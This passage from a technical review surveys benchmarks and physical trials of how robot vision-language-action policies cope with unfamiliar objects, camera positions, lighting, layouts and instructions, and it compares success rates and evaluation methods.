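The table gives success rates in per cent. OpenVLA is an older VLA, and OpenVLA-OFT is a later version of it. The OpenVLA-OFT model here was trained on all four suites together.

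| What changes | OpenVLA | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT with extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.5 | 94.2 | 97.6 | – |
| Camera position | 0.8 | 13.8 | 55.6 | 92.8 |
| Robot's starting pose | 3.5 | 6.0 | 21.7 | 30.3 |
| Wording of the instruction | 23.0 | 58.8 | 81.0 | 85.8 |
| Lighting | 8.1 | 85.0 | 92.7 | 94.9 |
| Background textures | 34.8 | 81.4 | 91.0 | 93.9 |
| Blur and other image noise | 15.2 | 79.0 | 78.6 | 89.3 |
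| Layout of objects | 28.5 | 68.9 | 68.7 | 77.6 |
| All variants | 15.6 | 53.6 | 67.9 | 79.6 |

New textures on the walls, floor and table lowered π0's score by 13 points and OpenVLA-OFT's by seven. Changes to the camera and the arm's starting pose mattered far more, although neither makes any object unfamiliar. π0's score fell from 94.2% to 6.0% when the arm started in a different pose.

A second camera on the robot's wrist explains some of the resistance to visual changes. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist camera. It scored 76.8% under new lighting, compared with 88.7% for the standard version, and 10.4% with the outside camera in new positions, compared with 56.4%. Both versions scored about 93% with new background textures, so the wrist camera doesn't explain why textures did so little harm.

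The layout score combines two changes with different effects. Adding unfamiliar objects as distractions had little effect on several models, including π0, but moving the target object lowered success significantly. Fei and colleagues conclude that the policies had partly memorised where the target usually is.

LIBERO-Plus never alters the target object itself. In terms of the earlier example, it replaces the tablecloth but leaves the mug white.

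*Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) changes the colour and texture of the objects the robot handles. The benchmark has 28 tasks for one or two arms and 19 test conditions, with 200 episodes for each task and condition. The paper compares π0.5 with ACT, a much smaller policy with no pretraining. Both learned from 100 demonstrations per task, none of which contained the changes.

Averaged over the visual changes, ACT's success rate fell by about 29 percentage points on both the one-armed and the two-armed tasks. π0.5's rate fell by only eight and ten points, but it started lower. In unchanged scenes, π0.5 averaged 21.2% success with one arm and 12.6% with two, compared with 29.2% and 44.5% for ACT.

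Morgan and colleagues reduce this problem by excluding tasks with a starting success rate below 10%. They report that rewording an instruction lowers the success rate of π0.5 with two arms by 24 points, a relative loss of 63.6%. These figures suggest a starting success rate of about 38% on the included tasks, so a ten-point loss from visual changes removes roughly a quarter of the successes.

π0.5's advantage over ACT has been attributed to its pretraining and its larger image encoder, which has about 400 million parameters compared with ACT's 11 million. The comparison can't show how much each contributes.

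Other changes in Colosseum V2 had quite different effects:

- **Object size:** Making an object larger often did no harm or even helped, because a bigger banana is easier to scoop up.
- **Starting positions:** Randomising them reduced ACT's success by 21.8% with one arm and 40.9% with two. For π0.5 the reductions were 12.9% and 51.4%.
- **Instructions:** ACT barely reacted to any change in the wording, even random words, so it probably ignores language. With two arms, π0.5 lost 63.6% of its success when the instruction was a paraphrase and 87.8% when it described another task.

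Only the loss under paraphrasing is clearly a fault, since a robot asked for a different task shouldn't complete the original one.

Yang and colleagues tested how changes in texture and lighting affect policies whose robot training data came from the real world. Their simulator, RoboLab, imitates DROID's robot set-up, and all the policies were fine-tuned on DROID's real demonstrations. On two simple tasks, including putting a banana in a bowl, π0.5 succeeded in 87.5% of episodes with new table textures, 85% with new backgrounds and 90% to 100% under altered lighting.

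The paper describes the models in general as robust to lighting, but π0 never succeeded with strong shadows or an overexposed scene. It also reports that new textures lowered success by less than 5%, which is harder to assess because the results table has no row for unchanged scenes.

### New objects and new categories

EBench has 26 tasks for a two-armed mobile robot, ranging from moving a bookmark to tightening a nut. Its object test replaces each item with a differently shaped one from the same category. The test objects, textures and phrasings don't appear in training. But the training data vary in the same ways, including in how objects and rooms look, so EBench is a milder test of novelty than LIBERO-Plus.

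The next table compares success on validation tasks with familiar and unseen objects, in per cent.

| Policy | Familiar objects | Unseen objects |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 44.9 | 39.8 |
| π0 | 41.3 | 32.3 |
| InternVLA-A1 | 33.1 | 20.8 |
| X-VLA | 28.3 | 22.7 |

The losses range from 5 to 12 points. π0.5's loss is not much larger than the 4.2-point standard deviation across its three runs on familiar objects. On the separate test set, the four policies scored 29% to 42% with new backgrounds or reworded instructions, and 21% to 41% with new objects.

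In *MESA*, Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026) also tested objects from categories absent from the robot's training tasks. They trained policies on about 7,000 demonstrations for a single arm and a similar number for two arms. The table shows success rates in per cent for π0, π0.5 and GR00T N1.6, a VLA from NVIDIA.

| Test | π0, one arm | π0.5, one arm | GR00T N1.6, two arms | π0.5, two arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
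| Familiar tasks | 43.1 | 62.8 | 47.0 | 68.7 |
| New positions | 42.2 | 68.6 | 46.2 | 70.5 |
| New objects of a known category | 34.0 | 55.4 | 36.7 | 48.1 |
| New combinations of known steps | 27.5 | 46.7 | 22.1 | 37.5 |
| New categories | 11.6 | 26.4 | 26.1 | 18.6 |

The rows contain partly different tasks, which is why π0.5 can score higher with new positions than on familiar tasks. When Wilcox and colleagues compared matching tasks, policies generally did worse with new positions and with new objects of a known category. They don't report this comparison for new categories, so some of the drop for those categories may come from differences in task difficulty.

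Even a change of colour can make an object hard to identify. The training data included a red bell pepper, but the policies had difficulty finding a green one, and some took a mango instead.

Failures with new categories also seem to come largely from choosing the wrong object. Wilcox and colleagues record whether a failed attempt completed a different task, such as putting the apple in the basket when the instruction was to put the orange there. They use this to calculate a language-following rate, which for π0.5 with one arm fell from 87.6% on familiar tasks to 44.1% on new categories.

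When controlling two arms, GR00T N1.6 followed instructions about new categories almost twice as often as π0.5 (55.6% against 28.7%), although it did worse on familiar tasks. Wilcox and colleagues suggest that GR00T N1.6 had kept more of its vision-language model's knowledge.

### Several changes at once

A new kitchen usually differs from the training scenes in several ways. If two changes had independent effects, the share of success that survives both would be the product of the shares that survive each one:

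s₁₂ / s₀ = (s₁ / s₀) × (s₂ / s₀)

Here s₀ is the success rate in the original scene, s₁ and s₂ are the rates under each change alone, and s₁₂ is the rate under both. If new lighting and a new camera position each preserved 80% of a policy's original success rate, then under this rule both together should preserve 64%. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials for each condition, and the policy consistently did worse than the rule predicts.

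On EBench, new objects, new backgrounds and reworded instructions together reduced the scores of the four policies to between 19% and 38%. Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026) later compared eight policies in *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench*, and each scored lowest under this mixture. The best policy overall, OpenWAM-α, succeeded in 61.5% of episodes with new backgrounds and 44.6% with the mixture.

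Yao and colleagues also let GPT-6 Astra, a general AI model without robot-specific training, control the robot directly. It received camera images and a description of one demonstration per task, then chose where the arms and base should move. It succeeded in 46.2% of episodes under the mixture, more than any of the eight trained policies, though its lead over OpenWAM-α was small.

The agent's scores on the four kinds of test varied by only 6.6 points, which Yao and colleagues present as a strength. But with fewer than 130 episodes per kind, chance could produce a spread of about that size, so the type of change may have had no effect. The agent's main weakness was physical precision. It succeeded in only 11.3% of episodes on tasks that required fine contact.

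The lowest scores come from VLA-GAUGE. Xiao and colleagues tested 12 LIBERO-trained VLAs on 270 new scenarios, with 50 attempts at each. Some scenarios are in-distribution, meaning they follow LIBERO's rules for tasks and layouts. Others introduce object categories, layouts, instructions or task structures that LIBERO doesn't contain.

The scenarios test six abilities. Those for visual perception, for example, change an object's category, shape or texture, or add similar-looking objects. The table gives success rates in per cent.

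| Ability | 12 models, in-distribution | 12 models, out-of-distribution | π0.5, in-distribution | π0.5, out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual perception | 45.0 | 8.3 | 71.3 | 49.1 |
| Understanding instructions | 33.2 | 7.2 | 67.0 | 42.7 |
| Common sense and world knowledge | 40.5 | 7.9 | 67.8 | 46.4 |
| Spatial reasoning | 16.0 | 8.4 | 47.9 | 47.1 |
| Choosing actions | 34.7 | 8.4 | 75.4 | 65.6 |
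| Combining skills | 28.1 | 2.8 | 55.4 | 22.0 |
| Average | 32.9 | 7.2 | 64.1 | 45.5 |

π0.5 alone accounts for more than half of the 7.2% out-of-distribution average. The other 11 models average 3.7%. SimpleVLA-RL, which reports 99.1% on LIBERO, scored 12.3% in-distribution and 0.9% out-of-distribution.

VLA-GAUGE runs in the same simulated environment as LIBERO, so a change of simulator can't explain these results. Xiao and colleagues imported many of their 3,089 objects from other collections, and any difference in style from LIBERO's objects may contribute. They also stop each attempt after 1.1 times the average number of steps a person needs, which leaves little time to recover from a failed grasp. The low in-distribution scores may therefore partly reflect slow execution.

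The out-of-distribution scores also show a floor effect, with 32 of the 72 (12 models on six abilities) at zero. A robot that reaches for the right object and drops it gets the same zero as one that never moves towards it. The floor also limits how far a weak model's score can fall. The VLA Nora lost 12 points out-of-distribution, compared with π0.5's 19, but its in-distribution score was only 12.

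To test combined perturbations, Xiao and colleagues use a different measure, the percentage of a model's original success that remains. They group perturbations into three categories: visual information, spatial structure and control of the robot.

| Categories combined | Changes included | Average success kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One | two: noise in the actions and a different starting pose | 16.5 |
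| Two | four, including object size and camera height | 8.5 |
| Three | eight, including background, object colour and hidden parts of the image | 2.9 |

The number of individual changes rises from two to four to eight as more categories are combined, so the decline could come from either. Xiao and colleagues also chose combinations that seriously harmed their two strongest models, which makes them closer to stress tests than to an ordinary move between kitchens. The first combination already cuts success by more than 80% on average, and it includes no change in appearance.

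Changing one factor at a time often had a much smaller effect. For the two strongest models, average success stayed between 92% and 103% of its original level when the diffuse lighting changed, but fell to 68% of that level when the target object was 20% larger.

### When the training data contain the tested changes

The last column of the LIBERO-Plus table shows the effect of extra training. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful trajectories with altered scenes, which raised its overall score from 67.9% to 79.6%. To keep the exact test variants out of training, they used different textures, distracting objects and noise settings, and offset the training cameras by five degrees from the test cameras.

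This prevents the policy from memorising individual test scenes, but it changes what the benchmark measures. Originally, a new camera position was unlike anything in the demonstrations. After the extra training, the policy had seen many camera positions, some only a few degrees from those in the test. The test cases are still new, but they vary in a way the policy has trained on, so the test is now largely in-distribution.

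The results for individual factors support this interpretation. Success with new camera positions rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but success with new starting poses for the robot, which the extra data didn't vary, rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. Starting pose was already the hardest factor for this model, so the lack of such data may not be the only reason for the small gain. Still, a score on a factor left out of training is better evidence of generalisation than the overall success rate of 79.6%.

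The extra training may still be useful. If a robot will work under varied cameras and lighting, its developers should include that variation in the training data. The resulting score indicates how well the policy handles the kinds of change they anticipated. To test how it handles unanticipated kinds, they would need to leave an entire kind of change out of the training data.

VLA-GAUGE's fine-tuning experiment raises a similar issue. Xiao and colleagues took scenarios that all 12 models had failed every time, split them into training and test sets, and created more variants of the training scenarios. In a mug placement task, they might replace a plain surface with a striped one. Fine-tuning π0.5 on successful demonstrations from this expanded training set improved its success on the test scenarios by 72.4 points.

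In a separate run, fine-tuning on combined changes raised the model's score under the four-change combination by 31.8 points. Training on LIBERO-Plus's single changes raised it by only 10.9 points, although that dataset contains more demonstrations. This suggests that combined changes teach the model something it doesn't learn from single changes.

Both gains come from very small test sets, six scenarios for the first and 11 for the second. The test scenarios differ from the training ones but come from the same collection, and the demonstrations target weaknesses already found with the benchmark. The experiment shows that π0.5 can learn these tasks from suitable data, but it provides much weaker evidence of how the model would handle objects and changes that were not included.

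### Comparing simulators with physical robots

A policy can fail in a simulator because the images look artificial or because the simulated arm responds to commands differently from the real one. Researchers can check for these problems by running the same policy on a physical robot and in a simulated copy of its surroundings.

Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues (2025), in *REALM*, first made their simulated arm move more like a real one. They replayed recorded commands and adjusted 14 values for friction and inertia in the joints to minimise

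L = Σ ‖q_real − q_sim‖²

where q_real and q_sim are the joint angles of the physical and simulated arms at the same moment. They then compared nearly 800 pairs of physical and simulated attempts, covering three VLAs, seven tasks and five kinds of visual or behavioural change. Each attempt received partial credit for stages such as reaching, grasping and lifting.

Progress in simulation correlated strongly with progress on the physical robot, both overall and under each individual change (p < 0.001 in every case). These p-values mean only that correlations this strong would be very unlikely if the two were unrelated. Most results also lay close to the line where simulated and physical progress are equal, which is better evidence for the simulator. However, the comparison used one type of robot in one laboratory scene and left out changes that affect only the instruction.

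In the full simulated benchmark, Sedlacek and colleagues tested 15 kinds of change on ten tasks. Replacing the target with an unseen object affected progress most, followed by moving the target. Changes in lighting and image quality had the smallest effects. These results agree with LIBERO-Plus that position matters and lighting matters relatively little, even though REALM's policies learned from real demonstrations. An unseen object changes the image, the instruction and the required movement at once, so the physical comparison supports the unseen-object result less directly than the results for purely visual changes.

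RoboLab's comparison is broader but less detailed. On its 120 tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 28.0% of episodes, π0-FAST (a variant of π0 that outputs compressed action symbols) in 15.5%, π0 in 5.0%, and a policy built on PaliGemma in 3.4%. Yang and colleagues compared these scores with results from RoboArena, a network of physical robots on which people judge pairs of policies without knowing which is which.

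The four policies ranked in the same order in RoboLab and RoboArena, a rank correlation of 1.00. The ordinary correlation between RoboLab's success rates and RoboArena's ratings was 0.68. With only four policies, two unrelated rankings would match exactly one time in 24. The comparison also uses only overall scores, so it doesn't show whether a policy fails on the same tasks or with the same objects in both.

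MESA's ranking also broadly agrees with RoboArena's. The main exception is that RoboArena ranks π0 below a similar model that had no robot pretraining, while π0 beats that model on MESA's one-armed tasks.

Morgan and colleagues checked Colosseum V2 against physical tests of ACT on five tasks under seven conditions. Simulated scores accounted for about half of the variation in physical ones (R² = 0.49, a correlation of 0.7). The simulator predicted relative losses better. When the team expressed each score as a percentage of success in the unchanged scene, simulation and hardware differed by 12.3 points on average. Some of the mismatch may be chance, because each physical score comes from only 20 attempts and has a standard error of up to 11 points. The seven conditions included recoloured and resized objects, but no new surface patterns or unfamiliar object categories.

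## How do robots cope with unfamiliar objects in controlled physical tests?

Physical tests include the slips, shadows and worn surfaces that simulators only approximate. But a person has to reset the scene after every attempt, so researchers usually test fewer objects than in simulation and run fewer trials with each. They have also defined "unseen" differently, so early scores are hard to compare with later ones.

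### What RT-1, RT-2 and OpenVLA counted as unseen

Google's RT-1 set the pattern for these tests. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained the model on demonstrations collected on 13 robots over 17 months in mock-up office kitchens, then compared its success on familiar instructions with its success under three kinds of change.

| Test | What was new | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Over 200 familiar instructions | object positions, time of day | 97 |
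| 21 unseen instructions | combinations of familiar objects and skills | 76 |
| 30 tasks with distractors | up to nine extra objects, some hiding the target | 83 |
| 22 tasks with new backgrounds | kitchens and counter surfaces | 59 |

The unseen instructions used only objects and skills from the training data. If the researchers withheld "pick up the apple", for example, other training instructions still involved the apple. The background score combines new kitchens with new counter surfaces, including a patterned tablecloth, so it doesn't measure the effect of patterns alone.

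A separate experiment shows more clearly how RT-1 coped with new objects. Using skills it had practised, it succeeded in 92% of attempts with familiar objects and 23% with objects absent from its training. When the researchers added simulated demonstrations with the new objects to the training data, success with the real ones rose to 87%. Most of the earlier failures therefore came from a lack of exposure to the objects, which were not especially hard to handle.

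The team also tried RT-1 in a real office kitchen. It succeeded in 88% of tasks with a new counter layout and lighting, 75% when unfamiliar distractors were added, and 50% when the task objects or their locations were new too. These percentages match seven successes in eight attempts, three in four, and four in eight, so they are very rough estimates.

In *RT-2* (2023), largely the same team tested new objects more directly. RT-2 learned from the same robot data as RT-1 but started from a large vision-language model, either PaLI-X or PaLM-E. The team tested new objects, backgrounds and environments in over 280 tasks, running each instruction one to five times. The table gives success rates as percentages.

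| Test | RT-1 | RT-2 with PaLI-X | RT-2 with PaLM-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 92 | 91 | 93 |
| New objects, easy | 31 | 70 | 84 |
| New objects, hard | 43 | 62 | 76 |
| New backgrounds, easy | 71 | 96 | 75 |
| New backgrounds, hard | 9 | 48 | 71 |
| New environments, easy | 26 | 63 | 36 |
| New environments, hard | 14 | 35 | 33 |
| Average of the six new conditions | 32 | 62 | 62 |

RT-1 and RT-2 did equally well on familiar tasks and differed only when something was new. Pretraining explains much of that difference. A five-billion-parameter RT-2 averaged a 42% success rate in the new conditions when it started from a pretrained model, but only 9% when it learned from robot data alone.

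The labels "easy" and "hard" are less reliable. RT-1 did better with the hard objects, which included a bird ornament and an egg separator, than with the easy ones, such as a banana and a pear. But every instruction for hard objects asked the robot only to pick something up, while six of the ten for easy objects asked it to move one thing near another. Most of the hard background tests also changed the objects as well as the background, because 14 of their 17 instructions came from the list of hard new objects.

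A further caveat to the PaLM-E scores is that the model's pretraining included robot images that could resemble the test scenes, although not the robot actions that went with them.

RT-2 could recognise objects that it couldn't handle. In a separate set-up with a robot trained to push blocks around a table, the model moved to the correct unfamiliar object but then lost control of it. A pen rolled off the table, and the robot pushed a banana too far from its centre of mass. *RT-2* concludes that web data helped the robot apply its skills to new things but taught it no new motions.

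Kim, Pertsch and colleagues (2024), in *OpenVLA*, divided novelty into four groups:

- **Visual:** new backgrounds, distractors, or colours and appearances of objects
- **Motion:** new positions and orientations
- **Physical:** new sizes and shapes
- **Semantic:** new target objects, instructions, or concepts from the internet

The hard new objects used to test RT-2 included a green cup and a large orange plate. Under this scheme, they could count as visual, physical or semantic changes, depending on which cups and plates were in the training data.

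Kim and colleagues tested each policy 170 times on a small WidowX arm, with ten attempts at each of 17 tasks, and another 60 times on the Google robot used for RT-1 and RT-2. They used the same starting arrangements for every policy. On the WidowX, OpenVLA outperformed RT-2-X, a version of RT-2 with about eight times as many parameters as OpenVLA, in every category except semantic novelty. On the Google robot, the two performed about equally well.

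Kim and colleagues attribute RT-2-X's semantic advantage to its larger web dataset and to the continued use of web data during robot training. This fits the results for RT-2, but the comparison with OpenVLA doesn't isolate the cause because the two models' robot data also differed. OpenVLA trained on 970,000 robot trajectories and RT-2-X on 350,000, and OpenVLA's developers cleaned their data more carefully.

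### One change at a time at a replica sink

In their tests of OpenVLA, Kim and colleagues defined novelty relative to scenes that another laboratory had recorded. Gao and colleagues, whose taxonomy sorts changes into visual, semantic and behavioural ones, argue that a copy of such a scene can differ from the original in unintended ways, such as lighting or camera angle. These differences may also cause failures.

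Gao and colleagues therefore recorded new demonstrations in their own test scene, a replica of a kitchen sink from the public dataset BridgeData V2. The four base tasks were to put a carrot on a plate, put a knife on a plate, turn a pot upright, and put a plate in the sink. They recorded 10 demonstrations for each of the first two tasks and 50 for each of the other two, then trained the policies on these demonstrations and BridgeData V2.

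The researchers tested OpenVLA, a smaller relative called MiniVLA, and an independent reimplementation of π0. The three policies made 885 attempts in total, with each policy making five attempts at every base task and five under each of 55 changes. The table groups the paper's individual results for changes to the scene and objects, shown as percentages. Most figures are based on 20 attempts, but those for the plate's colour are based on 15 and those for position on 40.

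| What changes | OpenVLA | MiniVLA | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 | 95 | 90 |
| Colour of the plate | 53 | 80 | 73 |
| Extra objects in the scene | 55 | 65 | 65 |
| Colour of the sink | 40 | 50 | 70 |
| Height of the table | 65 | 35 | 85 |
| Position of the object | 48 | 55 | 55 |
| Size or shape of the object | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| A different object | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| Camera position | 0 | 15 | 25 |

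Moving the camera hurt performance the most, as it did for some models in LIBERO-Plus. Of the changes to the objects, introducing a different one hurt the most. Across the three policies, the robot succeeded in six of 15 trials with a cup, four with a ball, one with a pizza and none with a spoon. The paper lists the spoon's instruction as one about turning a pot upright, which could explain the zero if it isn't a misprint.

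Smaller versions of familiar objects were almost as difficult. With a baby carrot and a small knife, the policies succeeded in three of 30 attempts, although the instructions still used the words "carrot" and "knife". A version of OpenVLA trained on a much larger, more varied mixture of robot datasets did no better, failing all ten attempts with the small objects and all ten with the camera moved.

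Changing the sink's colour reduced average success from 85% to 53%. Gao and colleagues used software to find the sink in each camera image and recolour it plain red or green, rather than repainting the sink itself. The study did not test unfamiliar patterns such as stripes.

The policies also made little use of general knowledge. They put the carrot on the plate in 12 of 15 attempts when the instruction named it, but failed all 15 when the instruction was to move "the object that is the same color as a basketball".

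### New colours and counts in VLA-REPLICA

Other laboratories can't easily repeat a test that depends on the conditions in one team's room. *VLA-REPLICA* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that anyone can rebuild for about $1,050. A small robot arm works inside a photographer's light box, which keeps the lighting constant. To arrange the objects, the tester lays a reference image over the live camera view and moves the objects until the two images match.

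Huang and colleagues recorded 50 demonstrations for each of ten tasks and trained nine policies on all 500. Six of the policies were pretrained VLAs, and the other three were trained from scratch. Each policy attempted each task 15 times, three times from each of five starting arrangements.

Eight tasks also have an out-of-distribution version:

- Four mainly change colours. For example, the robot practises putting bread on a red or blue plate and then has to use a yellow one.
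- Three change how often the robot must repeat an action. It practises pressing a button once or three times and then has to press it two, four or five times. Two of these also change a colour.
- One changes the number of blocks to put in a box and the colour of the box.

π0.5 had the highest in-distribution average, at 0.53, and fell to 0.39 out-of-distribution. MolmoAct2, another VLA, rose from 0.39 to 0.47. These averages aren't quite comparable, because the first covers ten tasks and the second eight. The next table uses only the eight shared tasks and separates colours from counting. Each pair gives success in per cent, first in-distribution and then out-of-distribution.

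| Policy | All eight tasks | Four colour tasks | Three counting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 56 → 39 | 75 → 63 | 33 → 11 |
| MolmoAct2 | 40 → 47 | 67 → 80 | 9 → 11 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 42 → 35 | 67 → 65 | 13 → 2 |
| π0 | 33 → 30 | 50 → 53 | 22 → 10 |
| SmolVLA | 30 → 27 | 50 → 43 | 13 → 9 |
| ACT (no pretraining) | 20 → 8 | 25 → 17 | 20 → 0 |

New colours made little difference to most of the pretrained policies shown here. π0.5 fell from 45 successes in 60 attempts to 38, a drop that could be due to chance. About half of its overall decline comes from the counting tasks, which test memory more than the ability to handle unfamiliar things.

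MolmoAct2 succeeded in 48 of 120 attempts in-distribution and 56 of 120 out-of-distribution, but this is also weak evidence that it does better with novelty, because chance could easily produce that gap. The largest gain was in stacking cubes, from 4 successes in 15 attempts to 9. The familiar task was to put a blue cube on a red one. In the new version, both cubes were green and either could go on top, which may have made the task easier, although π0.5 did slightly worse on it.

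After training on pink and yellow towels, ACT folded those colours in nine of 15 attempts but never folded a blue towel. The pretrained policy π0.5 folded the pink and yellow towels every time and the blue one in 12 of 15 attempts. Earlier training may have made new colours easier for the pretrained policies than for ACT.

A small camera shift reduced π0.5's success more than a new colour did. When Huang and colleagues moved the wrist camera two centimetres to the left, the model folded the familiar towels in only six of 15 attempts, compared with 11 when they turned off the box's lights. A test of unfamiliar objects in another laboratory could therefore give misleading results if the camera is slightly out of place.

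The reference images and calibration seem to control such differences well. When a newcomer built a second copy of the set-up elsewhere, the overall scores of four policies were within three percentage points of their original scores. Scores on single tasks varied more, since each came from only five attempts.

### Familiar controls in unfamiliar places

*Benchmarking Affordance Generalization with BusyBox* (Fortier, Adamson and colleagues, 2026) tested how robots handle familiar controls in new places, which require different movements. BusyBox is a 3D-printed device with six square modules, which hold buttons, sliders, a knob, switches, wires and a display. The modules snap together in any order and can face any of four directions.

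The researchers recorded 1,993 demonstrations on one arrangement of the device and used them to fine-tune π0.5 and GR00T N1.6. They gave each policy the same 60 instructions on three arrangements: the original, one with three modules moved, and one in which all five modules with controls were moved or turned. An attempt succeeded only if the robot completed the task within 30 seconds and left all other controls unchanged.

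Both policies did fairly well on the original device and much worse on the other two. When three modules were moved, the policies succeeded less often in every category, including the switches, which had stayed in place. Fortier and colleagues suspect the policies did worse on the switches because the wires now sat directly above them.

When a control had moved, π0.5 often froze, while GR00T N1.6 almost always reached for the control's position on the original device. GR00T N1.6 failed every wire task in the most altered arrangement, even though the wires module had only been turned upside down. It often pulled out a wire, but always one of the wrong colour, as if it had learned each wire's position rather than its appearance.

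Fortier and colleagues suggest that GR00T N1.6 relied on the positions of the robot's joints and made too little use of the camera that showed the whole device. In the demonstrations, operators moved the device by a few inches and turned it by up to 20 degrees, but the modules never changed places on it. A module's position on the device therefore predicted the right action as well as its appearance did.

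The results don't show whether these policies would still fail if they had practised on several arrangements. The test is also easier than using a new appliance, because every button and wire was the same as in training. On a microwave from another manufacturer, the controls would look different as well as being in different positions.

### RoboArena gives up control for variety

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) lets evaluators at seven universities choose their own test scenes, whereas a fixed test can include only those its designers think of. The evaluators all use the type of robot arm used to collect the DROID dataset. For each comparison, an evaluator arranges a scene, writes an instruction and runs two policies one after the other from closely matched starting positions.

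The comparison is blind, an advantage over trials in which developers know they are testing their own policy. After both attempts, the evaluator scores each policy's progress from 0 to 100, says which was better and explains why.

A standard way to turn such preferences into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each policy an ability score θ:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

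If A's score is one point higher than B's, evaluators should prefer A about 73% of the time. The fitting procedure finds the scores that make the recorded preferences most probable.

This model treats all comparisons alike, but a task that both policies almost always fail says little about which is better. Atreya and colleagues therefore add T hidden groups of tasks, each with its own difficulty:

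P(A preferred to B) = Σₜ νₜ · σ(θ_A + ψ_A,ₜ − τₜ) · [1 − σ(θ_B + ψ_B,ₜ − τₜ)]

Here νₜ is the share of comparisons in group t, τₜ is the group's difficulty, and ψ accounts for a policy being unusually good or bad at that group. Each term is the probability that A completes the task and B doesn't. The full version also allows ties.

If θ_A is 1, θ_B is 0 and the ψ values are zero, then on a task of difficulty 0, only A succeeds about 37% of the time and only B succeeds about 13% of the time. On a task of difficulty 4, these figures fall to about 5% and 2%, so most comparisons on hard tasks give no information about which policy is better.

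The procedure infers the unlabeled groups from the preferences. With seven policies and the default of 60 groups, it has to estimate 420 values of ψ from 612 comparisons, which is possible only because a penalty keeps those values close to zero.

To check the rankings, Atreya and colleagues asked evaluators to also run the other five policies on each task. They ranked the policies by average progress across the resulting 4,284 attempts and used this as the reference. The RoboArena rankings agreed with the reference better than those from an earlier fixed test with 17 tasks and 44 attempts per policy. About 100 pairwise comparisons were enough for a good ranking, and the ranking model with task groups was more accurate than the standard model.

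This check somewhat favours RoboArena, because the reference ranking uses the same scenes and tasks as the pairwise comparisons and takes more than a quarter of its attempts from them. The fixed test was judged against results on tasks it didn't contain. The study still shows that 17 tasks can give a poor idea of how policies rank across hundreds of other tasks, which matters when choosing a policy for varied use.

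RoboArena does not control how novel each test is to the policies. Atreya and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to change only the camera angle or only an object's position when evaluators choose everything themselves. The ranking also doesn't account for whether an object appeared in DROID, the dataset on which all these policies trained. A policy could get a high rating by doing very well with familiar cups, even if it does badly with unfamiliar tools.

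According to the evaluators' comments, different viewpoints, lighting and backgrounds caused fewer problems across all seven policies than tools, cloth or tasks that required precise alignment. According to a summary of the comments on π0-FAST, the strongest policy, patterned tables rarely caused problems, but dim light did cause them. A language model wrote this summary, and evaluators didn't repeat the tasks on plain tables for comparison, so it only suggests what to test under controlled conditions.

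### How many attempts are enough?

Suppose that one policy picks up an unfamiliar mug in seven of ten attempts and another in five of ten. The Wilson interval gives a range of long-run success rates that are compatible with such a result. For n attempts with an observed success rate p, its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| Successes | Observed rate | 95% interval |
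|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 70% | 40–89% |
| 5 of 10 | 50% | 24–76% |
| 70 of 100 | 70% | 60–78% |
| 50 of 100 | 50% | 40–60% |

With ten attempts each, the intervals overlap too much to tell which policy is better. If the policies were equally good and 12 of the 20 attempts succeeded overall, a gap of two or more successes would occur about 65% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 70% and 50%, researchers would need about 93 attempts with each policy.

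Few physical tests have that many attempts per condition. Gao and colleagues used five, and even five successes out of five are compatible with a long-run success rate of 57%. Their larger findings are better supported when the conditions are grouped. Together, the three policies succeeded in 51 of 60 attempts with nothing changed and eight of 60 with the camera moved, giving intervals of 74–92% and 7–24%.

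The ranking in VLA-REPLICA is less certain. In out-of-distribution tests, MolmoAct2 succeeded in 56 of 120 attempts and π0.5 in 47. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −5 to +20 percentage points, so either policy could be better. Huang and colleagues caution that their results don't establish significant differences between policies.

Even these intervals are too narrow for some purposes, because they are calculated as if every attempt were independent. In VLA-REPLICA, the 15 attempts at a task use only five arrangements. Gao and colleagues' 60 attempts with different objects involve a cup, a ball, a pizza and a spoon, with success rates from 0% to 40%. More attempts with the same ball would give a more precise score for that ball, but researchers need to test more objects to estimate how a robot handles unfamiliar objects in general.

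## What do developers' trials in unseen homes and with new tools show?

When developers test a robot in an unfamiliar house, the rooms, furniture, lighting and objects all change at once. This is closer to real use than a controlled test, in which researchers change a plate or a camera position and keep the rest of the scene fixed, but it makes it hard to tell which change caused a failure. The developers also decide which results to publish, and their training data are usually private.

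### π0.5 in new homes

Black and colleagues used π0.5 to control wheeled robots with arms in homes absent from its training data. The robots put dishes in the sink, made beds and picked clothes up off the floor. Some jobs took 10 to 15 minutes, whereas most earlier policies trained to work in new places did tasks of less than a minute. About 400 hours of the training data came from mobile robots in other homes. The rest included data from stationary robots, web images and text, and sessions in which a person talked the robot through a job.

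π0.5 chooses its actions in two steps. Given the instruction "clean the bedroom", it first writes a subtask, such as "pick up the pillow", and then produces the movements for that subtask:

π(a, ℓ̂ | o, ℓ) = π(a | o, ℓ̂) · π(ℓ̂ | o, ℓ)

Here ℓ is the overall instruction, ℓ̂ the subtask, o the observation and a the action chunk.

Black and colleagues trained versions of the model leaving out different sources of training data, to find out how much each source contributes. They tested these versions on whole cleaning jobs and on moving a named object of an unfamiliar kind into a drawer. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over steps such as putting away one object. The last column shows how often the robot followed the instruction in the drawer test.

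| Training data | Cleaning, success | Drawer, success | Drawer, instruction followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83 | 94 | 94 |
| No web data | 82 | 74 | 80 |
| No data from the other robots used for π0 | 67 | 49 | 67 |
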